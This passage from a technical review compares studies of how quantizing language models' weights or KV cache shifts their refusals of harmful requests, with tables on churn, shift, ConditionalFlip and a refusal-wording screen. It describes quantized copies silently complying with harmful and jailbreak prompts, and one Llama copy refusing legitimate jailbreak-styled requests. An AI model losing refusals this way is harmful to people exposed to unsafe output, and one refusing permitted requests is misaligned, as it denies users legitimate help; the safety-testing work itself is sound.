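| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Rounding a model to 4 bits is unlikely to improve its writing by eight points, so BERTScore probably reflected something besides quality, such as a change in style. The results are strong evidence against approving quantized copies based on such scores, but weaker evidence about whether a harder capability test would have flagged the same copies.

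The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. With a model as judge, the change was at most 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S copy, so the Llama-3.2-1B copy in that format would fall below the ten-point threshold. Changes still reached 56.8 points for AWQ and 51.4 for GPTQ, so the largest losses appear with either counting method.

Kadadekar also calculated the correlation between each quality measure and each safety measure within each model. All 36 pairs correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Chance would produce roughly this result if quality and safety were unrelated, since six random signs include both positive and negative ones 97% of the time. This result supports the view that quality scores do not predict safety, but it is not evidence that the relationship truly reverses from model to model.

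### Entropy, calibration and the refusal direction

Distributional measures are not necessarily better at finding these copies. Kadadekar compared the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, seven of which were hidden dangers, with their originals. The shift in entropy at the first token of the reply did not separate dangerous copies from the rest (p = 0.61), and changes in calibration did no better. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146*, which covers similar measurements, describes the entropy shift as specific to the quantization method and unrelated to danger.

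In the running example, swapping the probabilities of A and B leaves entropy unchanged, even if A begins a refusal and B begins an answer. Calibration summaries likewise describe how confident a model is, regardless of what it is confident about. Neither measures how much probability has moved from refusing to answering. KL divergence or total variation, measured at the start of replies to harmful requests, might have done better, but Kadadekar included neither in these tests.

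The refusal direction, a direction in the hidden states that largely controls whether a model refuses, also failed to identify the dangerous copies. Its cosine similarity with the original model's refusal direction was above 0.97 in every quantized copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both safe and dangerous copies. The tests covered only 11 copies, so they could have missed a weak relationship, but a weak relationship would not be useful for screening.

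### A screen based on refusal wording

Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. A model with stable safety training tends to refuse in stock phrases, and the dangerous copies used more varied openings and wrote longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines four changes relative to the original: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the share of openings that are unique, the entropy of the openings, and the average length of a refusal. The formula is

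RTSI = Σ_i w_i · φ_i

where φ_i is the size of the i-th change, rescaled so that the smallest in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The weight w_i is proportional to how strongly that change correlates with lost refusals. The GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. Its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average, and the share of unique openings had risen by about 41 percentage points.

With a threshold of 0.10, RTSI flagged all nine hidden dangers and a tenth copy that narrowly missed meeting the definition, while clearing 23 of the 45 quantized copies. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and threshold using the same 45 copies. Recalculating the weights with one copy left out at a time gave the same result, but the features and threshold stayed fixed. The share of unique openings alone caught nine of the ten, one fewer than the more complicated index.

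RTSI also requires both models' replies to harmful requests. Anyone who has those replies can count the refusals directly, so the index is more useful as a warning that wording has changed than as a substitute for a safety test.

### Churn and shift

Small changes to a model alter many individual replies, which adds a source of error to direct tests of refusal. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured this with 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The copies assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals did, but under greedy decoding only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals' word for word. A judge model labelled whether each reply complied with the request, and its label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts. The compliance rate changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2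 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. Rerunning the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts reproduced every reply exactly, so the software did not cause the differences.

Kaya uses "churn" for the share of prompts whose label changes and "shift" for the net change in the rate. Churn corresponds to the volume of answer flips in Nikolić and colleagues' analysis, and shift corresponds to the net change in score.

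Kaya tested refusal in two ways. In the fixed-opening test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a cooperative reply to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued the reply or refused. In the free-opening test, the model wrote its whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The table's counts for the 8-bit copies are calculated from Kaya's percentages.

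| Copy | Opening | Newly compliant | No longer compliant | Churn | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | Fixed | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | Fixed | 25 | 32 | 10.1% | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Fixed | 52 | 52 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit | Fixed | 68 | 33 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | Free | 13 | 54 | 16.8% | −10.3 |

The 4-bit copies of Llama and Qwen2.5 had almost the same churn in the fixed-opening test, but only Qwen2.5 became more compliant. Measuring churn alone would have missed this difference.

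Churn is even less informative when a model samples its replies. Two sampled runs of the unmodified Qwen2.5-3B received different labels on 15.1% of prompts, while a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy differed on 18.1%. For Llama, the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%. Neither increase was statistically clear. Larsen's experiments with random seeds also showed that a changed label on one prompt is weak evidence that the model itself has changed.

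### Two shifts in opposite directions

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 24.2% of the requests in the fixed-opening test, up from 18.0%. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often in the free-opening test, down from 45.0% to 34.8%. These two models each shifted in only one of the two tests, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either.

The direction of Qwen2.5's shift is more certain than its size. The judge missed many replies that a human rater considered harmful, often because the 128-token limit cut off the reply soon after the model began to comply. Kaya labelled a sample by hand without knowing which copy of the model produced each reply, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). Kaya was the only human rater, so the level of agreement between human raters is unknown.

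Llama's lower compliance, which may look like an improvement in safety, came with more refusals of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2% compared with 9.5%). The same copy's refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. The copy seems to react more strongly to jailbreak-like wording, so it refuses some legitimate requests along with the harmful ones.

### The size and pattern of the rounding error

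If any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding made Llama more cautious, the direction of the shift would depend on the model, and every 4-bit format should make it more cautious too. Kaya tested this with matched controls, which change the weights as much as rounding does but in a different pattern.

For a matrix of weights W, let E be the rounding error, the 4-bit values minus the original ones, so that the 4-bit copy is W + E. To make a shuffled control, Kaya rearranged the errors within each group of 64 weights, so every group kept the same set of errors in different places. The random controls replaced E with noise of equal overall size in each row. The mirrored control was W − E, which moves every weight equally far in the opposite direction. Two more versions were W + E/2 and W + 2E. The table shows the shift in compliance, in percentage points.

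| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, fixed opening | Llama-3.2-3B, free opening |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

A simple approximation predicts most of this. Suppose each weight i has a sensitivity g_i, the amount by which compliance changes when that weight rises slightly. Adding the error at strength a then gives

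shift ≈ a · Σ_i g_i E_i

The shift doubles when *a* doubles and reverses when *a* = −1. Shuffling keeps the errors the same size but no longer pairs each error with its own weight's sensitivity, so the terms should cancel on average. The six shuffled and random controls averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero.

The evidence is less clear for Llama. The part of the shift that does not reverse with the error, estimated as half the sum of the real and mirrored shifts, is −3.3 points, about a third of the real shift. All three shuffled controls for Llama also lowered compliance, by 4.8 points on average. Llama may therefore tend to become slightly more cautious under errors with the same values as rounding errors, wherever they fall.

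The controls also don't show that rounding error is especially harmful. Llama's six controls have a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real shift is a little under two standard deviations from their average. Changes as large as the rounding error can evidently move compliance by several points in either direction, depending on their pattern. A developer can't predict the result from the size of the error and has to test each copy.

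Average likelihood can miss such a shift. The version of Llama with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token on the original's harmless replies but was already 5.8 points less compliant.

Kaya also measured how far each version's hidden states had moved along the refusal direction, as distinct from whether the direction itself had changed. The hidden states of the 4-bit copies moved in line with their behaviour, Qwen2.5's away from refusal and Llama's slightly towards it. But one of Qwen2.5's random controls moved almost as far without a significant change in compliance. Qwen2.5's 4-bit copy moved even further in the free-opening test, where its compliance did not change significantly. Movement along the refusal direction therefore does not reliably predict a change in refusals.

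### Counting only the refusals that are lost

Some studies count only changes from refusal to compliance. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights alone and quantized the KV cache. Their main measure, ConditionalFlip (CF), is the share of the original model's refusals that become compliance:

CF = refusals that become compliance / original refusals

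Because this leaves out changes in the other direction, it is not enough to determine the new refusal rate. If r is the original refusal rate and G is the share of originally compliant replies that become refusals, then

new refusal rate = r(1 − CF) + (1 − r)G

The next table shows both kinds of change, calculated from the refusal rates that Xu and colleagues list beside CF. The first three rows are for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and the last is for 320 requests from HarmBench, a similar set.

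| Model and cache precision | CF | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 465 | 2 | 99.0% → 10.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 4-bit | 5.4% | 26 | 8 | 91.9% → 88.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 50 | 44 | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 12.0% | 25 | 61 | 65.3% → 76.6% |

CF is informative when the original model refuses nearly everything. Qwen originally complied with only five requests, so it could gain at most five refusals, and a CF of 90.3% must reflect a collapse. Quality checks also detected the collapse. Perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, and on a separate test the model refused 97% of harmless prompts, up from 5%, and could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

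Xu and colleagues present Mistral-7B as their example of a silent failure, because its perplexity rose by only 3% while it lost 15.2% of its refusals. The model lost 50 refusals but also gained 44. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time, so most of this CF is churn. The 3-bit cache made Llama-3.1 refuse considerably more often, even though its CF of 12.0% looks like a loss of safety.

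Yi is better evidence of a loss of refusals that perplexity would miss. Its perplexity also rose by about 3%, but 26 lost refusals against 8 gained would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time. On HarmBench, however, the same copy's refusal rate rose from 44.1% to 47.2%, so the loss may be limited to certain kinds of request.

The same problem affects claims about repairs. Giving each group of 64 values in the cache its own scale lowered Mistral's CF from 15.2% to 7.3%, which Xu and colleagues count as recovering 52% of the lost alignment. But Mistral's net loss was only 1.2 points, so the repair probably reduced churn more than it restored safety. For Qwen, keeping the first two layers' cache at full precision lowered CF from 90.3% to 1.9%, which was a real recovery because Qwen had almost no refusals to gain.

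CF still matters to someone who needs a model to keep particular refusals. If an organisation has checked that a model refuses a specific list of requests, 44 new refusals elsewhere do not make up for 50 new failures on that list. A study that makes an overall claim about safety should report gains as well as losses.

### Why studies of 4-bit copies disagree

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion than Kadadekar, who found that three of five AWQ copies were hidden dangers. They tested nine chat models at several temperatures and found that 4-bit AWQ did not raise attack success in seven of them. The clearest loss was in SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model to begin with, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

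This is partly because formats with similar numbers of bits produce different rounding errors. Kaya compared several formats on the same two models. The table shows the shift in compliance (in percentage points) and the increase in loss on the original model's harmless replies (in nats per token).

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B: loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift, fixed opening | Llama-3.2-3B: loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift, free opening |
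|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | – | – | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | – | −1.2 | – | +2.5 |

The GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 did not work, and the losses for Q4_K_M can't be compared with the others because it ran on different software. For Qwen2.5, MXFP4 caused the largest loss of likelihood but almost no shift. A developer could not have used either bits per weight or likelihood to identify which copies to worry about.

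Rounding error probably cannot explain the whole disagreement. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B with AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that refusals fell by more than 20 points under both methods, while Kaya found that compliance hardly changed under AWQ and fell under GPTQ. None of Kaya's six shuffled and random controls changed Llama's result by more than 7.3 points. The two studies made their quantized copies with different software, used different harmful prompts and counted refusals differently, and any of these could have contributed. Running both sets of prompts on both sets of copies, with one judge, would show how much of the gap comes from the copies.

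The two studies agree that Q4_K_M changes refusals little. By the judge's count, refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, and neither of Kaya's two models shifted significantly. Extra bits do not explain this, because plain rounding at the same 5.00 bits per weight raised Qwen2.5's compliance by 4.1 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after the full set of safety checks, so each copy still needs testing.
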